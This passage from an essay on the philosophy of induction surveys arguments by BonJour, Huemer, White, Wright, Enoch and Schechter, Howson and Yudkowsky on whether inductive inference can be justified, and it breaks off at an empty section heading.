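Reliabilists can tell people what would make their expectations justified, but not whether they have a reason to hold them. Laurence BonJour thought people needed a reason. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes his view that "having a reason is an essentially internalist notion", whatever externalists may say about knowledge. In *The justification of induction*, a chapter of his 1998 book *In Defense of Pure Reason*, he tried to show that people can find, by thought alone, a reason to trust induction. He was defending rationalism, the view that some synthetic claims have a priori justification, against empiricists, who deny this. He thought that if the only such claims were ones like "nothing is red and green all over", the empiricists would be wrong on a minor point but closer to the truth on what matters most.

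### BonJour's two steps

BonJour wanted to show that if the premise of a good inductive argument is true, its conclusion probably is too. According to *Bonjour's A Priori Justification of Induction*, his premise is that the proportion of observed As that are B settles at some fraction m/n as observations continue in suitably varied circumstances. The conclusion is that m/n of all As are B, and that this is an "objective regularity in the world".

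Imagine that several people draw from an urn at different times of day, reaching into different parts of it, and every ball is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out BonJour's argument in two steps, which for the urn would be:

1. So steady a result probably has some explanation other than chance.
2. The best explanation is that something makes balls from this urn white in general, including those nobody has drawn.

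BonJour held that we can see a priori that both steps are right. The philosophers David Armstrong and John Foster gave similar arguments. All three relied on inference to the best explanation, in which we conclude that the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence is probably true. Some philosophers think this is itself induction, in which case it can't give induction independent support.

The explanation also has to be more than a description. Armstrong pointed out that "all the balls, drawn and undrawn, are white" doesn't explain why the drawn ones were white, because part of it repeats what we wanted to explain and the rest is about other balls. So he thought we need a law of nature that makes things happen as they do. Many philosophers who follow Hume think there are no such laws, only patterns in what happens.

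The first step is very plausible for the urn. If half the balls were black, a hundred white draws in a row would have a probability of about one in 10³⁰. We also seem to expect a pattern to continue only if we think something explains it. Bhogal, in *Induction and the Glue of the World*, notes that between 2000 and 2009 the amount of cheese that Americans ate was very closely correlated with the number of people who died tangled in their bedsheets. Nobody thinks anything explains this correlation, so nobody uses cheese consumption to forecast these deaths.

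But a result that would be unlikely by chance may still be due to chance. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments on whether people can sense the future. In one, people guessed which of two curtains would have a picture behind it before a computer had chosen the curtain. When the picture was going to be erotic, they guessed right more often than chance would predict. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results. Huemer (2017), in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, says he still thinks the results were due to chance, because he already found it extremely improbable that later events could cause earlier ones. So BonJour's first step holds only when the explanations that compete with chance are not too improbable to begin with.

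### Could the law end today?

The second step faces a harder objection. Whatever has made the balls white might stop doing so at midnight, and a law that ends at midnight would explain the draws so far just as well as one that never ends. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, developed this objection against Armstrong, who thought a law was a kind of glue between two properties that could hold in one possible world and not in another. Beebee imagines God gluing two properties together for a few billion years and then removing the glue. She sees no reason why glue that can be missing from other possible worlds couldn't come off in ours.

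In a 2004 book, Foster replied that a law restricted to one period is "more mysterious, inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times. We would want to know why this particular midnight matters so much in the structure of the universe, and there would be no answer. Foster thought the law without an end was the better explanation because it leaves less unexplained.

Beebee answers that her explanation doesn't have to mention any particular moment, only that the two properties have been glued together *so far*. "Because Torres has been injured" is a good explanation of why Liverpool haven't scored against weak teams this season, though it leaves open when he will be back. She adds that we find laws that stop holding puzzling because we expect laws to last, and the sceptic is asking what entitles us to expect that.

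Her first answer seems to me to miss Foster's point, because a law that always holds has also held so far, so "so far" isn't a rival to "always". Foster compared the law that never ends with its actual rivals, the many possible laws that end at some particular time. His argument doesn't require the law to last for ever, since someone who expects the next ball to be white needs only that the law won't end before the next draw. If they thought it might end on any of the next ten thousand days, and had no reason to favour one, they would give its ending tomorrow a probability of one in ten thousand.

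Beebee's second answer is stronger. Somebody could pick tomorrow, and no observation so far would count against that choice. Foster would have to say that the more mysterious law is less probable, and that we can see this without evidence. That may be true, and it would also help explain why we expect green emeralds and not grue ones. But it is hardly more obvious than the claim that a hundred white draws make another white ball probable.

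Bhogal grants that Armstrong's argument wouldn't convince a sceptic, but distinguishes convincing a sceptic from building a coherent theory on which people have inductive knowledge. Foster's judgement about mysterious laws is a fair premise for building such a theory. Used this way, it is a judgement about which hypotheses are more probable before the evidence comes in, and Huemer argued that everyone who learns from experience has to rely on such judgements.

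### Huemer's argument from prior probabilities

Huemer started from Bayes' rule, by which a conclusion's probability given the evidence depends partly on its prior probability. So evidence can justify a conclusion only if we have some justification for rejecting the prior probabilities that would leave it improbable even given that evidence.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal watch somebody draw a hundred white balls in a row from an urn. Nobody has told them what is in the urn or whether each ball is put back.

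- Ann started out treating every proportion of white balls as equally likely, and she assumes that the balls go back.
- Ben started out treating every sequence of colours as equally likely.
- Cal treats the balls as coming from an urn that held 101 white and 101 black ones, and assumes that they don't go back.

Ann's probability that the next ball is white is 101/102, as in the original urn case. Carnap found that nobody could learn from experience with Ben's prior, so Ben's probability is still 1/2. Cal thinks that one white ball and 101 black ones remain, so his is 1/102.

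| | Probability, at the start, of a hundred white draws | Probability, after them, that the next is white |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/101 | 101/102 |
| Ben | about 8 in 10³¹ | 1/2 |
| Cal | about 3 in 10⁵⁸ | 1/102 |

All three are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Each would also be right in some situations. Ben's probabilities suit the tosses of a fair coin. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, compares views like Cal's to Russian roulette, where each pull that doesn't fire the gun makes the next more likely to fire it. So logic gives us no reason to prefer Ann's probabilities.

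The draws alone can't exclude every rival to Ann's view. They were far more likely on her view than on Ben's, and someone who had given her view a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and Ben's the rest, would now be almost certain that she was right. But Ben gave her view no chance, so the draws can't change his mind. And suppose Dee agreed with Ann about the first hundred draws but with Cal about what to expect after them. The hundred white balls were exactly as likely on Dee's view as on Ann's, so they can't favour Ann over Dee. Neither logic nor the draws can exclude Dee's probabilities, so something else would have to.

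Ann could appeal to other evidence, such as that other urns have gone on as they began. Huemer replies that this is another inference from observations, so it needs suitable prior probabilities of its own, and Dee could have different priors about urns in general. Appealing to still more evidence raises the same problem. Huemer concludes that the series of inferences has to end in probabilities justified a priori. Infinitists might ask why it has to end, but each step would need new observations, and people have made only a finite number.

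Huemer shows that the straight rule, which uses only the data and no priors, contradicts itself. Suppose we have seen three shamrocks, the first and third green and the second brown. We can find the probability that the next two are both green by taking them one at a time. The fourth is green with probability 2/3, and if it is, the fifth is green with probability 3/4, which gives 1/2. But we can also count pairs. Only one of the three pairs we can form from the observed shamrocks has two green members, which gives 1/3. Any rule that avoids such contradictions will agree with some priors and disagree with others. So anyone who adopts such a rule to avoid priors still needs a reason to reject the ones it disagrees with.

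### Rules, premises and Russell

Russell had argued by elimination that the principle of induction must be self-evident, since people can't learn it from experience. One objection, which Huemer himself had made in 2002, was that Russell treated a rule of inference as if it were a premise. A child can reason well from earlier loaves to the next one without any views about evidence, just as people use the word "know" correctly without being able to define it.

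He argues that it doesn't apply to his own argument, because priors aren't rules and aren't about evidence. Ann doesn't need to believe anything about induction or probability. She only needs some degree of confidence in ordinary claims such as "the 101st ball will be white" and "two-thirds of the balls are white". Carroll's tortoise could refuse to use a rule after accepting it as a premise, but nobody needs to give Ann a rule, since she and Dee both follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still disagree.

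I think this escapes the objection as people usually put it, but a critic could make a similar one. Ann's prior contains her confidence that the 101st ball will be white *if* the first hundred are, which looks very like a disposition to infer one from the other. If the child's disposition needs no justification, it isn't clear why Ann's confidence should. A reliabilist could say that her priors are good because they lead to true beliefs.

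Huemer has an answer to this, though it weakens his conclusion. If reliability justifies Ann's priors, their justification doesn't come from observation, so he counts it as a priori. He calls the resulting view "a theory of innate justified beliefs". His argument is therefore mainly against empiricism. It doesn't show that people have to *see* which priors are right, though he thinks they can.

### Sceptics and subjective Bayesians

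An empiricist could avoid the conclusion by denying that observations ever justify beliefs about the unobserved. Huemer replies that a theory of knowledge should fit the clearest cases. If someone asks a chemist what water consists of, the right answer is hydrogen and oxygen, not that no one knows. He adds that empiricism became popular largely because science succeeded, so it would be odd to reject science in order to keep empiricism. This is a good reply to empiricists who trust science, but it won't persuade someone who is sceptical of science too.

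Subjective Bayesians have a more interesting response, which is to let people start from any coherent priors and require only that they update them by Bayes' rule. On this view, Ben and Dee are as reasonable as Ann. Colin Howson, for example, compared priors to the premises of an argument, which logic doesn't supply. Subjective Bayesians often add that people's starting points matter less and less as the evidence builds up, because theorems show that under certain conditions people with different priors come to agree.

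Huemer accepts the theorems but doesn't think they help. They say that for any two suitable priors, enough evidence would bring the people who hold them close together. But for any amount of evidence people actually have, there are also priors that keep them as far apart as we like. Let p be the prior probability of a hypothesis, and let L be how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is then

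pL / (pL + 1 − p)

If L is 100, someone who starts at 50% ends at about 99%, but someone who starts at 0.01% ends at about 1%. We can reach any other figure between 0 and 100% by choosing p. A subjective Bayesian, who puts no limits on the prior, therefore can't call someone unreasonable for thinking that water consists of sodium and uranium, even if that person knows all the chemistry we know. Such a person could explain away every experiment by supposing that burning turns hydrogen into sodium and oxygen into uranium.

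The subjective Bayesian could say that our own priors still justify *our* beliefs. Huemer asks what could justify those priors if all we can say for them is that they obey the laws of probability. Someone who is 99.9999% confident, without any evidence, that there are eleven purple lions within a million miles can obey those laws too.

Huemer doesn't claim that every hypothesis has one correct prior, and the formula shows that he doesn't need to. If reasonable people could start anywhere between 10% and 90%, and L were 100, they would all end between 91.7% and 99.9%. This would explain why we find it so hard to say how probable the theory of evolution was before any evidence, and so much easier to say how probable it is now. Huemer doesn't provide a way to find the limits of the reasonable range, and he admits that nobody has yet been able to describe systematically which priors are rational.

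### Does induction fail only in special worlds?

The principle of indifference is an old proposal that we should treat possibilities as equally probable when we have no reason to favour any of them. In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, White (2015) used it to argue that we can be justified in thinking induction reliable before we use it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, induction will fail only if the world has a "very specific arrangement of things". The patterns we observe would have to hold while we watched and break when we began to rely on them. If we spread our confidence evenly over all the ways the world could be, we should give only a small share of it to such arrangements.

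Gerhard Schurz (2021) replied to White in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* with a result from learning theory, the mathematical study of methods that learn from data. No free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, imply that if every possible sequence of events is equally likely, every method of prediction has the same expected success. Schurz argues that the theorem refutes White's claim that the sequences in which induction does well far outnumber those in which it does badly.

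Three draws are enough to show why. There are eight possible sequences: WWW, WWB, WBW, WBB, BWW, BWB, BBW and BBB. Suppose someone predicts that the third ball will have the same colour as the second. They will be right in WWW, WBB, BWW and BBB. Someone who predicts the opposite colour will be right in the other four. If all eight sequences are equally likely, each of them has an even chance of being right, and so does someone who tosses a coin.

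Suppose someone makes a hundred such predictions in a row. They get ten or fewer right in only about one in 10¹⁷ of the possible sequences, so White is right that induction fails that badly only in a very special arrangement. His argument goes wrong because the sequences in which they get ninety or more right are just as rare. In about 96% of all sequences, they get between forty and sixty right. Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, reach a similar verdict on White's own test cases, finding that indifference makes induction no more accurate than random guessing.

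So White can't get what he wants by spreading his confidence evenly over sequences, which amounts to adopting Ben's prior. Schurz's *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction* calls the theorem "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". The theorem threatens induction itself only if we have to start with Ben's prior.

It is hard to see why we should. Ben's prior favours no sequence over any other, but it gives him strong opinions about an urn he knows nothing about. Before the first draw, he is more than 99.9% sure that between 48% and 52% of the next ten thousand balls will be white, while Ann gives this a probability of about 4%. He is also certain that no draw is evidence about any other. Ann has opinions too, because treating all proportions as equally likely makes some sequences more probable than others.

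Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, points out that his theorems cover more than this one prior. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, each does better than the other on equally many priors. But to conclude that neither method is better, we would have to give all these priors equal weight, and we could again ask why we must. Schurz doesn't say that we must adopt any particular prior. When Wolpert suggested that Schurz's own work favours a prior like Ann's, Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, denied relying on any particular prior.

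Huemer had already tried in 2009 to say why Ann's prior is better than Ben's. He proposed that we should be indifferent between the possibilities that *explain* the others. Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag, and then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off if it isn't. The marble's colour explains the lamp's state, so we should treat the three colours as equally likely, which gives a probability of 1/3 that the lamp is on. It would be a mistake to say 1/2 because the lamp is either on or off. Similarly, the chance of getting a white ball on each draw explains the sequence we get. If we treat all values of that chance as equally likely, the result is Ann's 101/102.

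Huemer's proposal gives the best reason so far for preferring Ann's prior, but it depends on a disputed view about chances. If laws and chances are only summaries of what happens, as many followers of Hume believe, then the sequence of draws explains the chance, not the other way round, and the proposal would support Ben. Huemer takes this as an argument against their view of laws, but Ben could use it to defend his own prior.

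Under Ann's prior, a universal law can also never become probable, so Huemer considered a revision that gives a probability of 1/4 to the hypothesis that something makes every outcome white. After 97 white balls in a row, this hypothesis has a probability of 98%, as he wanted. But after a *single* white ball, the revised prior gives a probability of 83% that the next will be white. Huemer found this "scarcely believable" and looked for further corrections, although he had no experiment or proof that 83% was too high.

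### How much can intuition support?

Huemer, BonJour and Foster all rely on how probable things seem on reflection. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 73% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some knowledge is a priori, and fewer than one in five rejected it. But the question wasn't about induction, and someone who thinks that only mathematics and logic are a priori could have answered yes.

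One worry is that people's intuitions differ. In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that students from different cultures disagreed about whether characters in philosophers' examples had knowledge, though later studies mostly failed to reproduce this. Disagreement about priors is better documented. Huemer lists Peirce, Wittgenstein and Keynes among philosophers who endorsed a distribution like Ben's. A gambler who feels that red is due after ten blacks treats the roulette wheel much as Cal treats the urn.

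The intuitionist can reply that people disagree much less about cases than about general principles. Someone who finds Ben's prior attractive in the abstract may change their mind on learning that it makes a thousand white balls irrelevant to the colour of the next one, and gamblers usually change their minds too. Huemer knows of no one who has proposed counterinduction as a general policy. This reply seems right. As with Carnap's formula, though, people agree only that a long run of white balls makes another more probable, and not on how much more.

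A second worry is that our intuitions about induction may only be a product of its past success. People have relied on induction all their lives, and it has mostly worked. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, like Reichenbach and Russell before him, traced our trust in induction to natural selection. If past success is why the principle of induction seems evident, then appealing to intuition may just be an indirect appeal to induction's record, and Hume had already argued that such an appeal is circular.

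This objection would be decisive if intuition were supposed to show that nature is uniform, because the people in Builes's two worlds have the same intuitions and so can't use them to work out which world they live in. But they also have the same evidence, and if the principle of induction is true, it is true of both groups. The remaining doubt is whether the principle would have seemed evident to us even if it were false.

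Intuitionists can say that evolutionary history explains how people became able to see the principle, not what their reason for it is. Russell similarly thought that a child needs pairs of things to learn that two and two are four, but that the pairs are not the reason to believe it. Intuitionists can also say that the theory of evolution rests on fossils and other observations, so anyone who uses it to discredit our sense of what observations support is relying on that sense. This second reply works against critics who want to keep the theory, but a sceptic could use the theory without accepting it, just to show that our beliefs undermine themselves.

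The most serious worry is that nobody has explained why intuitions about evidence should be true. Dogramaci's *Apriority* traces this challenge to the philosophers Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field. People who look at a tomato usually get its colour right because light from it reaches their eyes. No similar causal process connects the fact that one claim supports another to the person considering it. Field argued that we should give up our beliefs about a subject if we think nothing explains why they are reliable.

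There may be an answer for logic. Perhaps understanding "and" requires being willing to infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold", and perhaps the word gets its meaning from the inferences that preserve truth. If so, people who understand the word can hardly go wrong about those inferences. But an inductive inference doesn't preserve truth, since the next ball may be black, so no choice of meanings could guarantee its conclusion. And Ben seems to understand "white", "ball" and "next" as well as Ann does.

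Intuitionists disagree about what an intuition is, and this affects how they can reply. Huemer takes intuitions to be simply states in which something seems true, and thinks we may trust how things seem unless we have grounds for doubt. Keynes had proposed much the same standard. An advantage of this standard is that it covers both perception and intuition, but a palm reader may also have such states. Hasan, in *In Defense of Rationalism about Abductive Inference*, worries that mere seemings have no necessary connection with what is objectively probable. Hasan prefers to say that people are directly aware of relations of probability, where being aware of a relation requires that the relation exist. That secures the connection with truth, but, as with Keynes's view, we still need a way to tell when people really are aware of such a relation.

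Field's demand may also be too strong. Our explanation involving light and tomatoes comes from physics and biology, which people learned by observation and induction, so perception can't meet the demand independently either, as Alston had argued. I think this shows that we needn't give up the principle of induction just because we lack an explanation. Still, using everything we know, we can explain very well why eyesight is reliable, but not how anyone could tell that Ann's prior is better than Dee's. So it is reasonable to give this intuition some weight, but less than we give to what we see in front of us.

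Huemer ends by asking whether it is harder to believe that some coherent priors are irrational, although nobody can yet say in general which, or that no one is justified in believing that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen. The second is clearly harder to believe. But one could accept this and still deny that anyone sees which priors are right, because people might be entitled to start from some priors without seeing that they are right.

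## 2000–2025: Induction as a commitment made before the evidence

Ludwig Wittgenstein spent much of the last year and a half of his life on notes about certainty and doubt, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He noted that historians check stories about Napoleon, but not whether all the reports about him rest on forgery or faulty senses. Someone doing a sum trusts that the figures on the paper aren't changing by themselves. Wittgenstein didn't think this was careless, because nobody can test anything without leaving something else untested. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, quotes his comparison of these untested certainties to the hinges of a door. Our questions and doubts turn on them, and "the hinges must stay put" if the door is to turn.

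In *Humean Skepticism and Entitlement*, Echeverri (2025) suggests that Wittgenstein counted the uniformity of nature among the hinges. On one common reading, he and Hume both thought that people rely on uniformity without having reasons for it, though Hume explained this by human nature and Wittgenstein by upbringing in a community. But a community could also bring up its children to rely on palm reading. To defend induction, we need to explain why it is reasonable to rely on some hinges and not others.

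### Wright's entitlement

The British philosopher Crispin Wright proposed such an account in his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). He noticed that Hume's argument shows at most that nobody can get *evidence* for the uniformity principle. To conclude that inductive beliefs are unjustified, a sceptic must also assume that people may not rely on the principle without evidence. Wright denied this. He used "entitlement" for a right to accept a claim without needing any evidence for it, whether empirical or a priori.

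Wright's version of the uniformity principle is modest, holding only that the world "abounds in natural regularities". Like Millican, he sees uniformity as the background that makes observations count as evidence, not as a missing premise.

He described several kinds of entitlement and applied two of them to uniformity. One comes from Reichenbach's argument that induction is our best bet. Imagine Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where he can find nothing to eat except some brightly coloured fruits that even the birds leave alone. He has no evidence that they are edible. But if they are, he will live only by eating them, and if they aren't, he will be no worse off than if he had starved. Wright called this a strategic entitlement. Crusoe's lasts only as long as his predicament, but people have a permanent one to accept a claim if:

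1. they have no sufficient reason to believe that it is untrue, and
2. in every context, acting as if they had a justified belief in it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the facts are, and sometimes does better.

Echeverri sets out the case for uniformity in a table:

| | Nature is uniform | Nature is haphazard |
|---|---|---|
| Trust uniformity and reason inductively | Many true beliefs | Few true beliefs |
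| Don't | Few true beliefs | Few true beliefs |

The weak point is the assumption that no other method would work if nature were haphazard. Wright admitted that nature could be haphazard in many ways, and that we can't rule out in advance that another method would work in some of them. Reichenbach faced the same problem with the clairvoyant, who might predict correctly even in a haphazard world.

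Wright's other argument avoids this column by starting from the need to make decisions. To choose between two courses of action, people need to know what each would lead to, and there are facts about this only if nature has enough regularities. Since nobody can avoid making decisions, Wright argued, we are entitled to trust that there are enough regularities unless we have reason to think otherwise. He added that we know of no better sign of a regularity than inductive evidence, so it is rational to rely on induction to find out what the regularities are.

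Bain had defended his postulate in a similar way, but Wright asks us to trust much less. We can't infer from Wright's weaker claim which patterns will continue. People who expect emeralds to be grue can also trust that nature is full of regularities, and as many observed cases support their expectation as ours. Wright noted in passing that Goodman's riddle was perhaps the most serious problem for Reichenbach's argument, and it seems just as serious for Wright's own.

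### Can anyone trust at will?

Wright granted, at least for the sake of argument, that it is irrational to believe something without any evidence. So he said we are entitled to *accept* uniformity, roughly as a court must presume a defendant innocent whatever its members privately believe. But he saw that acceptance was too weak. Someone who only acts as if their eyes are working can figure out what they would believe if they were, but can't rationally come to believe that it is snowing. Similarly, someone undecided about whether nature is regular might bet on a white ball but couldn't really expect one. Wright concluded that we must be entitled to *trust* that nature is regular, and that this trust has to exclude doubt.

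Echeverri thinks the arguments for entitlement can't support an attitude that strong. We have no evidence about whether the number of planets in the universe is even, so trusting that it is even would go too far, however useful the trust might be. Suppose Carlos studies the table above. He can see that he has nothing to lose by reasoning inductively, but he can still say that, for all he knows, nature is haphazard. To argue himself out of this doubt, he would have to reason that he has no evidence for uniformity but trusts it because he wants many true beliefs and needs that trust to get them, which looks very like wishful thinking.

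Wright later answered, in a passage Echeverri quotes, that entitlements are like welfare rights, which people can have without knowing about them. Nobody has to reason as Carlos does, he says, because we already trust uniformity and only want to know whether our trust is legitimate. Echeverri replies that biologists can show that a seal's way of hunting is the best available to it, but that this doesn't make the seal rational in the sense that matters in the debate with Hume. I think this reply is right about what Carlos can say to himself once he has begun to doubt, but less convincing as an objection to the trust of people who have never doubted.

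Echeverri also argues that trusting uniformity helps us reach the truth only if nature is uniform. In his example, Sara looks for a good taqueria in Mexico City with a map she trusts, and her trust helps her find one only if the map is accurate. This objection seems too demanding. The table was meant to show that trusting is the best policy for someone who doesn't know whether nature is uniform, and Sara may likewise be wise to follow her only map even if it turns out to be a fake.

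Two other objections concern the beliefs we build on this trust. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* argues that it is hard to see how knowledge could rest on something less secure than itself. If we merely trust that nature is regular, our belief that bread nourishes might seem no better than trust. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite worry, that we could too easily turn an entitlement into a justified belief. For example, if we are justified in believing that bread always nourishes, we could infer that nature contains at least one regularity, and so seem to gain a justified belief in part of what we had only trusted. Wright blocks such inferences by denying that evidence for a claim is always evidence for whatever follows from it. That view of evidence is defensible, but it has the odd consequence that someone could be justified in believing a thousand particular laws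 and still have no evidence that there are any laws.

### Would the same conditions license rival commitments?

Wright described another kind of entitlement, for what people take for granted in a particular inquiry. Suppose I count the books on a shelf and get 26. I took for granted that my eyes and memory were working, and that no books appeared or vanished while I was counting. I could check my eyesight, but I would then have to trust my eyes when I read the optician's report. Wright thought we may take something for granted in an inquiry if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would depend on further assumptions of "no more secure a prior standing", and so on without end.

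Wright asked whether these conditions would also protect superstitions. Suppose someone tries to predict tomorrow's winners at Newmarket racecourse by rolling a pair of dice for each horse, and takes for granted that the dice are a good guide. Wright answered that they aren't entitled to assume this, because we could easily collect evidence against the dice by methods that are more secure to begin with.

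He then considered a harder case, a supposed faculty for detecting facts about other possible worlds, whose results nobody could check in any other way. He thought we might be entitled to trust our judgements about what is possible, but not to adopt a particular theory of what makes them true.

Wright's answer about the dice is good enough for most gamblers, who rely on induction in the rest of their lives. But counterinductivists would treat a record of losing horses as evidence for the dice. Any defence of their rule would rely on that rule or on something they find no more secure, so they seem to meet the condition about further assumptions as well as we do. Wright could reply that their rule has nearly always failed, which gives them sufficient reason to think it unreliable. Its past failures do give them that reason if the principle of induction is true. It seems, then, that we need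 the principle to decide who is entitled to what, and that an entitlement to trust in uniformity can't replace it.

### Projects nobody can give up

David Enoch and Joshua Schechter tried to draw the line between good and bad commitments without relying on what anyone already accepts. In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?* (2008), they asked why people are justified in using their most basic methods, the ones they don't support by any others. Their main example was inference to the best explanation. They argued that people rationally ought to engage in certain projects, such as explaining the world around them, deciding what to do and planning for the future. A person is justified in using a basic method, unless something counts against it, if there is a project of this kind in which:

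1. they can succeed by using the method, and
2. they can't succeed if the method is ineffective.

A method is ineffective for someone if they can't succeed by using it. So the second condition means that if they can succeed at all, they can succeed with this method. Possibilities too remote to help anyone in our situation don't count, such as a world where mystical contemplation makes everything clear at once.

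Enoch and Schechter took the idea from Reichenbach, who described a blind man lost in the mountains. The man feels a trail with his stick and follows it, although it might lead over a precipice, because he has no other way out. This justifies him in following the trail but not in believing that he will survive, and Reichenbach thought our position with induction was similar. Enoch and Schechter went further and claimed that we are justified in *believing* what we conclude using our basic methods, because rationality requires us to try to understand the world, whereas it doesn't require anyone to want to survive.

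Enoch and Schechter also considered a community that uses counterinduction as a basic method. Its members might be unable to explain or predict anything unless counterinduction works. But they can't succeed with it either, so they fail the first condition. Enoch and Schechter described them as suffering from "an extreme case of bad epistemic luck". This is a better answer than Wright's because it doesn't depend on what the members think of their own record.

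A drawback of this view is that our own justification also depends on luck. We meet the first condition only if we can in fact succeed by reasoning as we do, and we can't tell whether we can without using those same methods. Enoch and Schechter accepted that their view is externalist in this way. They said they were giving a theorist's explanation of why people are justified, not a reason that people need to have. Their view is therefore open to the internalist's complaint against reliabilism.

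Reichenbach's argument had justified infinitely many rules besides his own, so Enoch and Schechter asked whether their argument does too. They replied that inferring the *third worst* explanation would never succeed, while a method only slightly different from ours might also be justified, which they didn't find troubling. They guessed that no method is both close enough to ours to succeed and too crazy to be justified, but Goodman's riddle seems to supply one. Someone might reason exactly as we do about everything up to 2030, but expect emeralds examined after that to be blue. If this person dies in 2029, they will have explained the world about as well as anyone. They could succeed with their method, and whenever they could have succeeded with ours, theirs would have done just as well. Their method seems to meet both conditions, but hardly anyone would say they were justified in expecting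 blue emeralds.

### Howson's logic without justified premises

Colin Howson proposed a way to defend inductive reasoning without deciding which commitments are good. In *Hume's Problem* (2000), which de Canson reconstructs in detail, he argued that an inductive inference can be sound in the way a deductive one is, whatever the status of its premises. He counted a person's prior probabilities among those premises. With the priors included, he said, inductive arguments "don't give you something for nothing", and their conclusions don't go beyond their premises, contrary to what most philosophers say.

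Ann and Cal, for example, drew opposite conclusions from the same hundred white balls, because Cal assumed that the urn had started with 101 balls of each colour and that no ball was put back. Both calculated correctly from their own priors. In Howson's view, we can use logic to work out what follows from a prior, but not to choose the prior.

The rule of inference is updating by Bayes' rule, also called conditionalisation. When someone learns E and nothing else, their new probability for H should be their old probability for H given E:

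P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

For example, someone who thinks a die is fair gives a six a probability of 1/3, supposing the roll is even. If they then learn that the roll is even, their probability for a six should become 1/3.

Howson calls a conclusion sound even when it rests on an unjustified prior, which may seem unsatisfying. De Canson defends this part of his view by drawing on Peirce, who held that we "must begin with all the prejudices which we actually have". On this view, people need to justify changing their beliefs, but not the beliefs they already hold, unless they come to have a real doubt about them.

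### De Canson's objection

De Canson nevertheless thinks Howson's solution fails, because conditionalisation requires people to change their beliefs as little as the evidence allows. There is no point in staying so close to earlier beliefs that had no justification. If Cal had no reason for his assumptions about the urn, it is hard to see why he should now be 101/102 confident that the next ball is black.

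De Canson distinguishes two versions of the rule. On the first, people ought not to combine certain priors with certain later beliefs. Cal could comply by giving up his assumptions about the urn, so this version doesn't settle what he should expect from the next ball. On the second, *if* people have certain priors, they ought to adopt certain later beliefs. De Canson argues that Howson needs the second version, since he wants a rule for what people should infer, but that nobody can justify this version without justifying the priors. One of the main arguments for it, by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, shows that conditionalising is the best way to form accurate beliefs *as judged by one's priors*. The argument therefore supports the rule only if those priors can be trusted.

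This seems right about the second version, but Howson may not need that version. Deductive logic doesn't require people to believe whatever follows from their beliefs either. Someone who believes that all swans are white, and then learns that a certain black bird is a swan, should give up the first belief. Howson could say that his logic likewise only rules out inconsistent combinations of beliefs.

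That would keep his comparison with deduction but leave very little of his answer to Hume, since, as Ramsey knew, people can be consistent without reasoning inductively.

De Canson leaves Howson's followers with two options. They can keep conditionalisation and explain which priors are justified, though orthodox Bayesians say almost nothing about this. Or they can still treat induction as a question about how to change one's beliefs but look for a rule other than conditionalisation, as Ramsey did when he turned to habits that lead to truth. Either way, De Canson thinks they should keep Howson's idea that a person who learns something new revises a whole view of the world, and doesn't just move from a few observations to a single prediction.

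### Yudkowsky's loop

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), also thinks we have to start from the minds we have, but he doesn't exempt anything from justification. He grants that Bayes' rule doesn't solve the problem of induction and that counterinductive minds could defend their priors by saying, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

Yudkowsky proposes that we treat whether to trust our own reasoning as an ordinary question. We can look at how well induction has worked, whether the universe seems regular enough for it to work, and where our brains came from. Natural selection shaped our brains for life on the savanna, not for mathematics, which is a reason to distrust some of their conclusions, but it would have eliminated brains that learned nothing from experience. All of this uses the reasoning we are examining. Yudkowsky replies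 that we have nothing else to use, since no argument could persuade something that doesn't already reason, such as a rock.

He denies that this permits circular arguments in general. A sheet of paper might read "Everything on this sheet of paper is true" and "The mass of a helium atom is 20 grams". If we could learn the mass of helium from this, we could find out about the world without looking at it. Nothing about how the second sentence came to be there connects it with helium, but we can explain how evolution and experience could have given people roughly accurate expectations.

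The paper is a premise-circular argument that would support any mass equally well. Yudkowsky's loop, by contrast, uses induction without taking "induction is reliable" as a premise, and it could have failed, because we might have found that our predictions were usually wrong. He says that if the future stopped resembling the past, even at the most basic level, he would have to question the principle that it will. His loop is like Papineau's consistency check in this respect, though it draws on more of what we know.

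But the counterinductive minds have a loop too. Yudkowsky could say that such minds would not have survived, but we reach that conclusion by induction from fossils and experiments. So his loop can help us correct mistakes in our inductive reasoning, but it can't help anyone choose between the two kinds of mind.

A later forum post, *All knowledge is circularly justified*, describes a similar loop that includes intuition. It argues that if we keep asking why we believe something, we eventually reach an intuition. We can support our trust in intuitions by pointing to experience and evolution, but both arguments depend on assumptions we accept by intuition. The author finds this loop more attractive than the alternative, which is to stop at something with no justification at all.

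One reader objected that it isn't clear whether circular support is worth anything. The author replied that if it isn't, nothing is justified, so we may as well assume that circular support can justify beliefs. This is a poor argument, since an unwelcome conclusion can still be true. Another reader mentioned coherentism, but the counterinductive minds are a problem for that view too, unless we have some reason to prefer one coherent set of beliefs to another.

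Even so, the loop describes something people do. For instance, records of roulette wheels can discredit the gambler's intuition that red is due. But we rely on another intuition when we treat the records as evidence, and we couldn't use any record to discredit that intuition without relying on it.

### Must a commitment seem true?

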